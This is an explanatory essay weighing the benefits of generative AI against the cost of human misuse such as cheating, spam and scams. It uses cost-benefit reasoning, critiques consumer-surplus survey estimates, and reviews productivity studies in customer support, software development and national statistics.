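# Does generative AI do more good than harm once cheating, spam and influence operations are counted?

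## How to judge whether a technology does more good than harm

Generative AI models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text, images, audio or code on request. People use them to look things up, draft letters, write software and get advice. Some also use them to hand in essays they did not write, send fraudulent email in bulk or run fake political accounts. These uses are misuse, meaning use that deceives someone or breaks a rule they rely on. The question is whether people as a whole are better off with the technology than they would be without it, counting the misuse.

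A list of abuses cannot show whether generative AI does more good than harm. A thousand documented scam emails written with AI show that scammers use it, but not how many of those emails they would have written anyway, what the emails cost their victims, or what everyone else gained from the same software. A list of benefits has the same gaps. Both lists also depend on which cases get reported, and a faked essay is more likely to make the news than a tenant using AI to understand her lease.

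### The sum

Cost-benefit analysis, the method governments use to compare roads, vaccination programmes and regulations, puts the two lists into one sum:

*Net social benefit = users' surplus + producers' profit + gains to others − harm to others − cost of defences*

Users' surplus, which economists call consumer surplus, is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. One way to measure it is to find the smallest payment for which a person would give the product up, known as willingness to accept. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used this method in *What is Generative AI Worth?* and estimated a surplus of $172 billion a year for American adults. They describe their work as "not a full welfare analysis" because it leaves out the producers' side and effects on third parties, such as lost expertise or faster scientific discovery. A more accurate survey of users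 would not fill these gaps.

Producers' profit covers the companies that make the models and the firms that use them to make something else. The model makers' profit may well be smaller than the gain to others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured around 3% of the social returns from the major technological advances of the late twentieth century. The first two terms can overlap. An employee may want $100 to give up ChatGPT because it speeds up her work, so adding her employer's extra output in full would count part of the same gain twice.

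Gains to others go to people who never use the tool, such as someone who downloads a free program that a volunteer wrote with AI. Harm to others is the harm that cheating does to teachers, spam does to readers and influence operations do to voters.

The cost of defences is easy to forget, but it can be large even when there is little visible harm. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, divides the costs of a risk into three kinds: impact costs, when the bad thing happens; correction costs, for putting it right; and prevention costs, for stopping it. A university that replaces take-home essays with supervised exams pays a prevention cost, even in years when nobody cheats.

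Each benefit or harm is measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without generative AI. The UK government similarly requires its analysts to keep a "business as usual" option through to the end of an appraisal, as the benchmark for the other options. Students were buying essays and copying from friends, and spam was filling inboxes, long before ChatGPT. If a student who would have copied from a friend now copies from a chatbot, the amount of cheating has not changed. Similarly, the benefit to someone who would have found the answer with a search engine is only the minutes saved.

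Some harms and benefits can't sensibly be priced. The UK government tells analysts to value effects in money where they can, to use some other number where they can't, and to use words where neither is feasible. It gives national security as an example of something that generally has no money value. The effect of covert propaganda on an election probably has none either. When analysts can price the benefit but not the harm, they can calculate a "switching value", the level an assumption would have to reach to change the verdict. In this case, it is the amount of harm that would cancel the benefit. They can then check whether any evidence points to harm of that size.

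### Harm that falls on someone else

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who acts. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase gave the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crop. *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) reworks this example with numbers. Each extra steer earns the rancher less than the one before, and each does $15 of damage.

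| Herd size | Rancher's gain from the last steer | Crop damage from the last steer | Total gain minus total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $15 | $25 |
| 2 | $30 | $15 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $15 | $45 |
| 4 | $10 | $15 | $40 |

A rancher who pays nothing for the damaged crop keeps all four steers, because the fourth still brings in $10. Three is best once the farmer's losses are counted too, and a rancher who had to pay $15 a steer would choose to stop there. Much AI misuse has the same structure. Someone who sends a thousand machine-written emails pays almost nothing for them, while the recipients lose time opening and deleting them.

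Miceli focuses mainly on a less obvious point in the example, that the rule determines who the offender is. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer who shoots a stray becomes the criminal. With the right fines, either rule results in three steers, but enforcement costs differ. Suppose catching and fining the offender costs $3 per offence. Outlawing crop damage then leads to three offences and a net gain of $36, while letting cattle roam and outlawing the shooting leads to one offence and a net gain of $42.

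The definition of misuse also depends on rules. Drafting with ChatGPT is cheating only in courses that forbid it. A university could halve its count of misuse by changing the rule, and might save a good deal on enforcement. Whether anyone would be better off depends on what the rule was meant to protect.

### When the harm is lost information

The rule often protected information. An employer can't see how able an applicant is before hiring, and a university can't directly see what a student knows. Both rely on observable signals, such as a grade or a tailored letter, which reveal ability because less able people need more time, mental effort or money to produce them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out this condition. If a signal is equally hard or expensive for everyone to produce, people facing the same rewards make the same choice about it, and the employer can't tell them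 apart.

Suppose an able applicant needs one hour to write a cover letter tailored to a job, a weak applicant needs four, and either would spend up to two hours for a chance at the job. Only the able applicant writes a letter, so the employer can identify able applicants by who sends one, almost without reading the letters. If AI cuts the writing time to zero for both, everyone sends a tailored letter and the employer learns nothing from it.

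Whether that is a loss to society depends on more numbers. Suppose ten able and ten weak people want one job, which each values at twenty hours of their time. Before AI, only the able people apply. Each spends an hour writing a letter for a one-in-ten chance worth two hours, and so comes out an hour ahead. With AI, writing takes no time and all twenty apply, so each gets a one-in-twenty chance worth one hour. The able applicants are as well off as before, and the weak ones are each an hour better off. Applicants as a group gain ten hours, which equals the writing time saved.

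The employer, choosing blind, now hires a weak applicant half the time. If an able worker would produce the equivalent of 100 hours more than a weak one, the expected loss is 50 hours, and the change leaves everyone together 40 hours worse off. If the difference between workers is only ten hours, the expected loss is five, and the change is an improvement. (This ignores the time it takes to read ten more letters.)

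The example also shows how surveys of users can mislead. Once everybody has AI, any applicant who gave it up alone would lose the equivalent of an hour. A weak applicant would no longer have a chance at the job, and an able one would spend an hour applying for a chance worth only an hour. Adding up the compensation that each of the twenty would want for giving up AI therefore gives a value of twenty hours. But they have gained only ten hours compared with a world where nobody has AI, and their answers don't include the employer's loss.

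Spence was fairly sceptical about the social value of signals. The main example in his paper has two groups of workers, which we can suppose are the same size. Workers in the first group produce 1 each, and workers in the second produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2, and it teaches them nothing useful. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. If *y\** is above 1, the less productive don't buy the education, because 2 − *y\** is less than the 1 they get without it. If *y\** is below 2, the more productive do buy it, because 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts people perfectly. But with no signal, the employer would have paid everyone the average, 1.5. The signal leaves both groups worse off, because the first gets 1 and the second gets less than 1.5 after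 spending more than 0.5 on education. This result depends on the sizes of the groups. If the less productive are more than half of the workers, the average wage without a signal is below 1.5, and the more productive can come out ahead with the signal if the threshold is low enough, though the less productive still lose.

Spence accepted that getting the right people into the right jobs has value in itself. An AI tool that destroys a signal therefore removes both useful sorting and wasted effort, and only measurement can show which effect is larger. For coding jobs on one freelance platform, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates that the lost sorting slightly outweighs the saved effort, with total surplus falling by 1%. The sorting may also disappear while the wasted effort continues. Spence showed that a job requirement can persist even when it conveys nothing, because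 anyone who skips it alone gets lower pay.

### Whether a cheater's gain counts

Suppose a student saves ten hours by having ChatGPT write an essay, while classmates and future employers lose the equivalent of six hours. The same facts yield a net gain of four hours if the student's benefit is counted and a net loss of six if it is not.

Cost-benefit analysts call the question of whose gains and losses count a problem of standing, by analogy with the right to bring a case in court. *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986) introduced the term. *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) divides the problem into where the boundary of the analysis runs, who inside it counts, and which of those people's preferences count. Traditionally, benefits count "to whomsoever they accrue", but *The concept of standing in benefit-cost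 analysis* (Zerbe, 2018) points out that practice is more complicated and that the treatment of criminal activity is a key issue.

Economists have argued since 1968 about whether to count a criminal's gain as a benefit. That year, Gary Becker's model treated crime as an externality and subtracted the offender's benefit from the victim's loss. In Miceli's account of the debate, George Stigler objected in 1970 that there is no evidence society values the pleasure someone gets from arson. Lewin and Trumbull argued in 1990 that calling an act criminal already expresses a judgement that it has no social value. David Friedman replied in 2000 that sorting people into deserving and undeserving at the start assumes the conclusion, since any rule against the undeserving will then count as efficient. Steven Shavell had earlier suggested a middle position, that society gives little credit for enjoying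 a victim's suffering but is more willing to credit an ordinary gain, such as getting somewhere on time.

The evening a student saves by cheating looks like an ordinary gain in Shavell's sense. Friedman's point also seems strong here, because excluding cheaters' gains at the start partly settles whether the net benefit is positive. It is probably best to count these gains and then also show the total without them. Polinsky and Shavell have noted that in the study of law enforcement, the choice whether to count such gains affects only how much deterrence is worthwhile. But when the net benefit could be positive or negative, that choice can reverse the answer.

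Surveys of how much users value generative AI can include the value of cheating. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked respondents whether they would accept a single payment to give up all their uses of it together, so the total already includes any value that some of them got from cheating.

### Money that a scam moves

If a scammer tricks a pensioner out of £1,000, the pensioner is £1,000 poorer and the scammer £1,000 richer. The UK government defines an economic transfer as money that passes from one party to another with no good or service in return, and tells analysts that transfers do not in themselves make society better or worse off. Its examples are taxes, grants, benefits and fines. It doesn't list theft, but the loss and gain from a theft also cancel out if the analyst counts the thief's gain as a gain to society.

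On that treatment the £1,000 cancels out, and the social cost of the scam consists of the rest: the hours the scammer could have spent on something useful, the victim's distress and time on the phone to the bank, the scam filters, and the genuine messages that people no longer trust. These are real costs because they use up time and resources that nobody gets back. If the thief's gain isn't counted, the £1,000 is a social cost too. It can also be one without any moral judgement about the thief. The UK government counts value to UK residents, so money that a British victim loses to a gang abroad is a loss in its assessment.

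Headline figures for fraud usually count only the money stolen, so they are a poor measure of social cost. They are too high if the thief's gain cancels the victim's loss, and too low if it doesn't, because they leave out the other costs of fraud. An analyst who cancels the transfer should still show it separately. The UK government requires this when analysing who gains and who loses, and a pensioner's savings matter more to her than the same sum does to most people.

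### The whole technology or the next step

The cattle table supports two correct answers to whether the herd does more good than harm. A herd of four is worth $40 more than no herd, but adding the fourth steer brings in only $10 and destroys $15 of crops.

Net social benefit, as defined above, compares the whole technology with a world that lacks it. Few people ever face that choice, though it is the natural reading of the question. A legislator decides whether to require a safeguard, a company decides whether to release the next model, and a school decides whether to allow a tool for homework. Each of these decisions should be judged by the difference that one change would make. A large positive total is therefore no argument against restricting a harmful use, and evidence that one use does net harm is weak evidence about the total. Averages mislead for the same reason, since the most valuable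 uses may be easy to keep while most of the damage comes from a few that are easy to restrict.

### Scope

The harms counted here are those that people do with the technology, namely cheating, spam, floods of machine-written submissions and influence operations. A complete account would add job losses, the energy that data centres consume and the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Those harms rest on different evidence, and nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe from past data. The benefits of generative AI could therefore outweigh the harms from misuse but not all the harms combined.

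## What users say generative AI is worth to them

The estimate of $172 billion a year comes from a single yes-or-no question. In March 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. The researchers offered each respondent only one sum, picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Most people find it easier to judge whether a given sum is enough than to name the smallest sum they would accept.

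The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, with quotas to match the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers turned away anyone who had never used generative AI and got 1,908 usable responses. Of these respondents, 44% used it regularly, 41% occasionally and 15% had used it only once or twice. To catch people who ticked boxes without reading, one question listed an invented AI product among the real ones, and nobody ticked it. The team had run a similar survey in July 2025, with 1,491 usable responses.

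The answers measure consumer surplus directly, so there is no need to subtract the price. A subscriber who gives up AI for a month also saves her $20 subscription, so she would ask for $20 less than if the tool were free.

### From the answers to a total

Suppose four users would want $5, $20, $75 and $300 to go without AI for a month, an average of $100. The researchers can't see these amounts, but they can work out the average from who refuses which offer. Each user refuses every offer below her own amount, so all four refuse $4, two refuse $50 and one refuses $200. On a graph of the share refusing against the size of the offer, the area under the line is the average value. Each user is a quarter of the group, so she adds a quarter of her amount to the area. The four add $1.25, $5, $18.75 and $75, which total $100.

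In the real survey the researchers knew the share refusing at only seven offers, so they fitted a smooth curve, a logit, to the answers. It can be written as:

*Share refusing an offer of p = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b)*

Here *m* is the median, the offer that half of users would refuse, and *b* sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The researchers measured the area under the curve from $0 to $500 to get the mean value per user. They multiplied it by 12 months and by the number of users, which they took from a separate adoption survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming.

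| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Mean × users × 12 | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |
| Median × users × 12 | $4.0 billion | $15.9 billion |

About $31 billion of the $56 billion increase comes from higher valuations at the old number of users. About $19 billion comes from extra users at the old valuation, and the rest comes from the combined effect of the two changes.

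### Most of the value comes from a minority of users

The last row of the table, which multiplies the median valuation by the number of users, is a sensitivity check. It doesn't estimate total surplus, which is the mean times the number of users. If five users would want $0, $2, $11, $100 and $500 to give up AI, they would lose $613 between them if it disappeared, but five times the median is only $55. The median calculation shows that more than nine tenths of the $172 billion depends on some users valuing AI far more than the typical user does, so errors in the highest valuations matter much more than errors in the rest.

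About 12% of the people offered $500 refused it, or about 33 of roughly 270 people if the seven offers were equally common. If 12% of users are counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half.

Someone who would want $2,000 also counts as $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call the cap conservative, and they say the total may be an underestimate. They are right about the direction, but the choice of cap also has a very large effect on the answer. The published mean and median imply that *b* is about 0.41. When *b* is below 1, refusals fall so slowly that the area under the curve keeps growing without limit as the cap rises, and with no cap the average would be infinite. The same curve gives these totals at other caps:

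| Highest value counted | Mean per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $53 billion |
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $279 billion |

No user's true value is infinite, and the curve is based only on answers to offers of up to $500. It also seems to fit poorly near the top, because it implies that between 17% and 18% of users would refuse $500, when only 12% did. This error raises the estimate while the cap lowers it, and it is hard to say which matters more without knowing what the people who refused $500 would have accepted. Including a few higher offers in the next survey would help a good deal.

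### How the estimate has changed

The first widely reported figure was $97 billion for 2024. In a set of lecture slides, Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month and by 12. Collis also gives the raw share of users who preferred to keep AI at each offer:

| Offer | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
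| Share keeping AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of about $98, so the average doesn't depend on fitting a logit curve. Half of that area lies between $150 and $400, and the researchers made no offers between those amounts. Yet 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for $1.

The dates of these early surveys are hard to reconcile. Collis dates the $98 figure to the end of 2024. The April 2026 paper gives the same figure for July 2025 and describes its December 2024 survey as a smaller one, with 502 people and a median of $0.52. The raw shares above cross 50% a little above $3, close to the $3.39 median reported for July 2025, so the two $98 figures could come from the same survey under different dates. Either way, the rise from $97 billion to $116 billion reflects only a larger number of users, since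 both totals use the same value per user.

On a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the figure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, and the growth came from new users. If each user's value was no higher than $124.50, a total of $183 billion requires at least 122 million users. The average could have fallen without anyone liking AI less, because people who start using a product late are often less keen on it than early users. The fall could also be chance. With about 270 people per offer, a share of 12% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

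Some independent evidence suggests that value per user had been rising before then. Caoui (2025) used data from a website where people compare answers from two language models and pick the better one, and estimated that surplus per user grew by 38% to 54% between 2024 and 2025. The increase is worth $37.40 to $52.90 a month, which implies a starting value of about $98, the same as in the Stanford survey. The estimate therefore supports the growth in value but is probably not a separate check on its level.

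### Whether people mean what they say

No respondent in the AI surveys received the money or lost access to anything. Some people who refuse an imaginary $500 in a three-minute survey might accept it if they saw the cash. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this concern but argue that the bias is probably similar in every wave, which makes the changes between waves more reliable than the levels.

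Some of the same researchers have tested another free product with real money. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on an economics blog, describes the method. The researchers offered people between $1 and $1,000 to stay off Facebook for a month and told them that 1 in 200 would have their choice carried out. They then monitored whether the chosen participants logged on, and paid only those who stayed off. Brynjolfsson (2025) presents one such study, in which the median value was $37.76 a month. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook with real stakes were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones, whereas the usual worry is that hypothetical surveys overstate value. This may be because it is easier to say you would quit Facebook than to do it. If AI is similar, the $172 billion is too low. But one ratio for one social network is weak evidence about chatbots, and it is of little help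 in estimating the value to the users with the highest valuations, who matter most here.

*What AI is actually worth*, a post on a personal blog, argues that the true figure is lower, at about $25 billion, with a plausible range of $5 billion to $60 billion. Its main argument is that people demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The post cites a review of many goods that found an average ratio of about seven to one, and dividing $172 billion by seven gives about $25 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that the payment people would accept is the right measure for something they already have.

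Both measures compare life with AI to life without it, but the payment a person would accept to give up AI assumes she already has it, while the price she would pay for it assumes she doesn't. Economic theory predicts that the two should be fairly close for a good that takes up a small part of someone's budget. A sevenfold gap would suggest that part of the payment people would accept reflects a dislike of losing things, and that part may not belong in a comparison with a world where nobody had AI to lose. But the sevenfold ratio is an average across many goods and may not apply to chatbots, for which nobody seems to have published both measures. The result of dividing by seven is best treated as a rough low estimate.

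The post's other arguments are weaker. It cuts the estimate again because people could fall back on Google Search or Wikipedia, but respondents knew they would keep both, so their answers already allow for it. Another argument is that 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay $20 a month for something supposedly worth $124.50. The likely reason is that they can use the free version. Someone who gets $124.50 of value from it has no reason to subscribe unless the paid version is worth at least $20 more. The number of subscribers therefore depends on how many people value the upgrade, and is weak evidence of what AI itself is worth to users.

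### Whether the sample uses AI more than most people do

Payment records are more useful as a check on the sample. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) analysed credit and debit card data covering 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for a product from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, the four providers the study covers. Nearly all of those who paid were on plans costing $30 a month or less.

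In the Stanford survey a month earlier, 25.5% of AI users said they had a paid subscription. If 56% of adults use AI, about 14% of adults have a paid subscription, nearly five times the share in the card data. Part of the gap exists because the survey counted employer-paid subscriptions and covered every AI product, while Egan and colleagues left out subscriptions bought by businesses. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people who take online surveys also use AI more heavily than other users do.

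Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that online respondents may be unusually engaged with technology. They think this is less of a problem because they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from elsewhere. That corrects the number of users but not how much each respondent uses AI. Frequency of use is the strongest predictor of value in their results, and regular users' median is $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users. A sample with too many regular users would therefore overstate the average by an unknown but possibly substantial amount.

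Other limits probably make the estimate too low. The count leaves out users over 64. People may not have thought of the AI built into search results and customer service when they answered. Losing AI for a year might also be worse than losing it for twelve separate months, because people can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year.

### Work use and the companies' share

Nearly half of respondents (48.6%) use AI for their jobs, and their median valuation is about $9 a month higher than that of otherwise similar users who don't. *What AI is actually worth* would exclude this value from the consumer total and leave it to business accounts. That seems wrong when the worker keeps the benefit, for example by finishing early or doing less of a task she dislikes. But an analyst who includes it can't also add the full output gains measured in studies of AI at work, because some of the value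 would be counted twice.

Collis and Brynjolfsson compare the $97 billion for 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue for four large providers, in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*. The comparison suggests that users were getting most of the value at that point. It doesn't show how much producers gained, because revenue is not profit and the four companies' sales leave out what other firms earn by using AI.

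This might continue because a company that raises its price risks losing customers to a rival. In the card data, between 20% and 45% of customers stay with a major provider for a year, which is low for a subscription, and switching rises around the release of new models. Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers care much more about having some AI service than about which one. That estimate also supports the decision to ask about all AI tools at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could move to Gemini and lose very little, so adding up separate valuations for each product would miss most of what people would lose if all of them disappeared.

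### How much misuse the figure includes

The $172 billion includes whatever cheating is worth to the people who do it, and there is no way to subtract that part using the survey's own data. In the survey, 54% said they used AI for writing, but no question covered whether any of that writing broke a rule.

Excluding people aged 18 to 24, who made up 11.8% of the sample, gives a rough adjustment for cheating. If they valued AI as much as the average user, the total would fall to about $152 billion. This is a drastic correction, since many of them aren't students and students also use AI for things their teachers allow. It could still be too small if cheaters are common among the people who refused $500, as they might be if they expected to fail a course without AI. The results on age are weak evidence against this, because older users gave higher valuations than younger ones with similar habits.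 The figure excludes school pupils under 18.

Spammers and propagandists hardly affect the survey's total. Even if 10,000 of them in the United States were each counted at the full $500 a month, they would add $60 million a year, less than 0.05% of the total. The survey leaves out almost all of what these people gain from spam and influence operations, and all of the harm they do to everyone else.

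Harm to the users themselves, such as lost skills or what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call "digital addiction", is harder to separate out because some of it can raise the valuation. Someone who has stopped practising writing, or who feels unable to get through an evening without a chatbot, may want a large payment to give it up for a month. The valuation measures the loss of AI after people have rearranged their work and habits around it, and that loss can be worse than never having had it.

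The same applies to the alternatives that AI has displaced. One objection in *Accounting for free goods in GDP* to valuing only a few free products in this way is that the benefits from others may have declined. If a question-and-answer forum has emptied because its members now ask chatbots, a person who gives up AI can't return to the forum as it was. Her answer then reflects the loss of both, although she would still have the forum if AI had never existed.

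Part of the value users report may come from not falling behind others, as with the job applicants who need AI only because their rivals have it. Measuring that part separately would require asking users about a world where nobody has the product.

The March 2026 total, taken at face value, equals $835 a year for every American aged 18 to 64. If no other benefits are counted, harm to others and the cost of defences would have to reach that amount per person to cancel it out. On the sceptical estimate of $25 billion, they would have to reach about $121.

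## Productivity gains at work and in research

Users in the Stanford survey put a value on what AI does for them, but their employers, customers and people who have never used a chatbot may gain as well. The main evidence on the size of these gains comes from productivity studies, which measure tasks, finished products, pay or a country's output. The gain usually looks smaller the further the measure is from a single task.

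### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from American small businesses by text chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

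Only two people could run the training, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. This made it possible to compare the change in agents who had the assistant with the change in those who didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Agents had been resolving 1.97 problems an hour, and the assistant raised this by 0.30, or 15%. A simpler comparison gives 24%, partly because the agents who got the assistant were already more productive. Chats became shorter and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved and the customers' ratings barely changed, so the extra speed doesn't seem to have made the service worse.

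The gains varied widely among agents. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more problems an hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. This is probably because the developers trained the AI on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers, so it was most useful to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best agents.

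Problems resolved per hour is a better measure of benefit than most, because a resolved problem is close to what the customer wants. Resolving 15% more problems an hour means spending 13% less working time on each. It is harder to tell who received the benefit. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on individual pay, but managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's income, so the agents may have received some of it. Agents also gained in ways this measure leaves out, as customers were politer to those who had the assistant and fewer new agents quit.

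### From code to software that people use

Software developers have had larger gains, and more of their work leaves a public record. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

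AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found a 1.46-fold increase. The rest of the increase occurred for all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or automated review might explain it, but so might something unrelated to AI. The true effect at this company is therefore probably between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. This range depends on the method, and two alternative methods give a much smaller average effect from adopting AI.

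Developers do not seem to have split changes in two to hit a target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 and they were active on only about one extra day a month. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slower problems, such as code that nobody on the team understands well enough to maintain.

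Some of the extra work fell to reviewers. The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers did much of the reviewing that humans no longer did. This is an externality within a company, because the author saves time while the reviewer either loses time or checks less carefully and leaves the risk to whoever uses the software. Similarly, when an office worker passes a low-quality AI document to a colleague, the colleague has to fix it.

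In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. That is about $37 for each extra pull request if AI caused the entire increase, or $61 if it caused only a 1.46-fold rise. These figures exclude the reviewers' time but are small next to an engineer's salary. Whether the company and its customers gained much therefore depends mainly on what the extra pull requests were worth, which He and colleagues did not measure.

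Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came closer to measuring it in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by following the work to later stages. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone.

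| What developers produce | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

Some of the increase may reflect people adopting tools just before they get busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, went on to make 23% more commits than the developers they were matched with. But that is far below the 180% increase for AI tools, and the timing of adoption can't explain why the effect shrinks from one stage to the next.

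Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, test it and decide when to release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Fitted to the autocomplete results, their model of each stage comes to:

*Y = (0.75 × X^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)*

Here *X* is the factor by which material arriving from the previous stage increases, and *Y* is the factor by which this stage's output increases if the people there do the same amount of work as before. *Y* rises by 43% if *X* doubles, and by only 59% if *X* becomes infinite.

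The losses build up over the five steps between lines of code and releases. Autocomplete more than tripled the lines of code, which by the formula yields 9.1% more releases, close to the observed 10.2%. Even an unlimited supply of code would yield only 9.5% more, so better autocomplete would add almost nothing. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, probably because they also take over some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. The model is very simplified, but it suggests that the gain in finished software will depend on how much of the reviewing and testing AI takes over.

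Average gains across all programmers are lower still. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, trained software to detect AI-written functions in Python code. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

### Whether anyone uses the extra software

More releases help the public only if people use them. Apple's App Store had 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026. Demirer and colleagues estimated the total use of each month's new apps and extensions in their first three months, using ratings for Apple's store and downloads for Google's Android and Chrome stores. The totals were flat or falling in all three stores.

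New apps could still benefit people without raising total use, by replacing apps that suited them less well. Demirer and colleagues reject this explanation because a growing share of new apps reach almost nobody. On Apple's store, the share with at least ten ratings after three months fell from about 21% to 14%. Rejecting the explanation on this basis seems hasty. If the number of new apps doubled over the same period, about a third more of them reached ten ratings, and some users may well have found something better. The flat totals are stronger evidence that there was no new app that millions of people wanted and could not have had before.

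Whether faster work makes people better off depends on what happens to the time saved. A developer who finishes the same work in half the time and takes the rest of the day off gains even if she produces no more software. But the developers at the company with the doubling target worked slightly more days, so most of the benefit there has to come from what the added changes do for customers. If a change does nothing for them, the time spent writing and reviewing it is wasted.

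Competition creates another gap between private and social gains. Suppose a new budgeting app takes 10,000 users from an older one that is almost as good. The new developer's income is mostly the old developer's loss, and society gains only the small difference in quality. Counting new apps, or their makers' revenue, would greatly overstate the benefit.

App store data may also understate it. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, including everything made by the company with the doubling target. They also exclude small programs that people write with AI for their own use, such as one to organise photographs. Three months is also a short time for an app to find users.

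### Pay and working hours

If AI makes workers more productive, some of the gain might appear in their pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark by linking survey answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours. The late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including software development, journalism, teaching and customer support. The study compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

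The average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect above 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots every day. Some adopters moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to shift the average.

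This is strong evidence that chatbots had not raised pay much in Denmark by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence that they had not raised output. Pay often responds slowly to productivity, and 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks at work, so their employers may have benefited instead. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because they had company accounts only up to 2022.

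Gains within the 2% limit could still matter. On a salary of $5,000 a month, 2% is $100, not far below the average value that American users put on AI. The records also end before developers had the coding agents that account for most of the increase on GitHub, so they don't cover any effect of those agents on pay.

### The national figures

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.4% in American businesses outside farming in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. If the slower rate had continued, output per hour would now be about 5% lower.

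Much of this faster growth came before many people were using generative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had little effect on productivity growth so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They note that most firms either don't use AI or don't use it very intensively.

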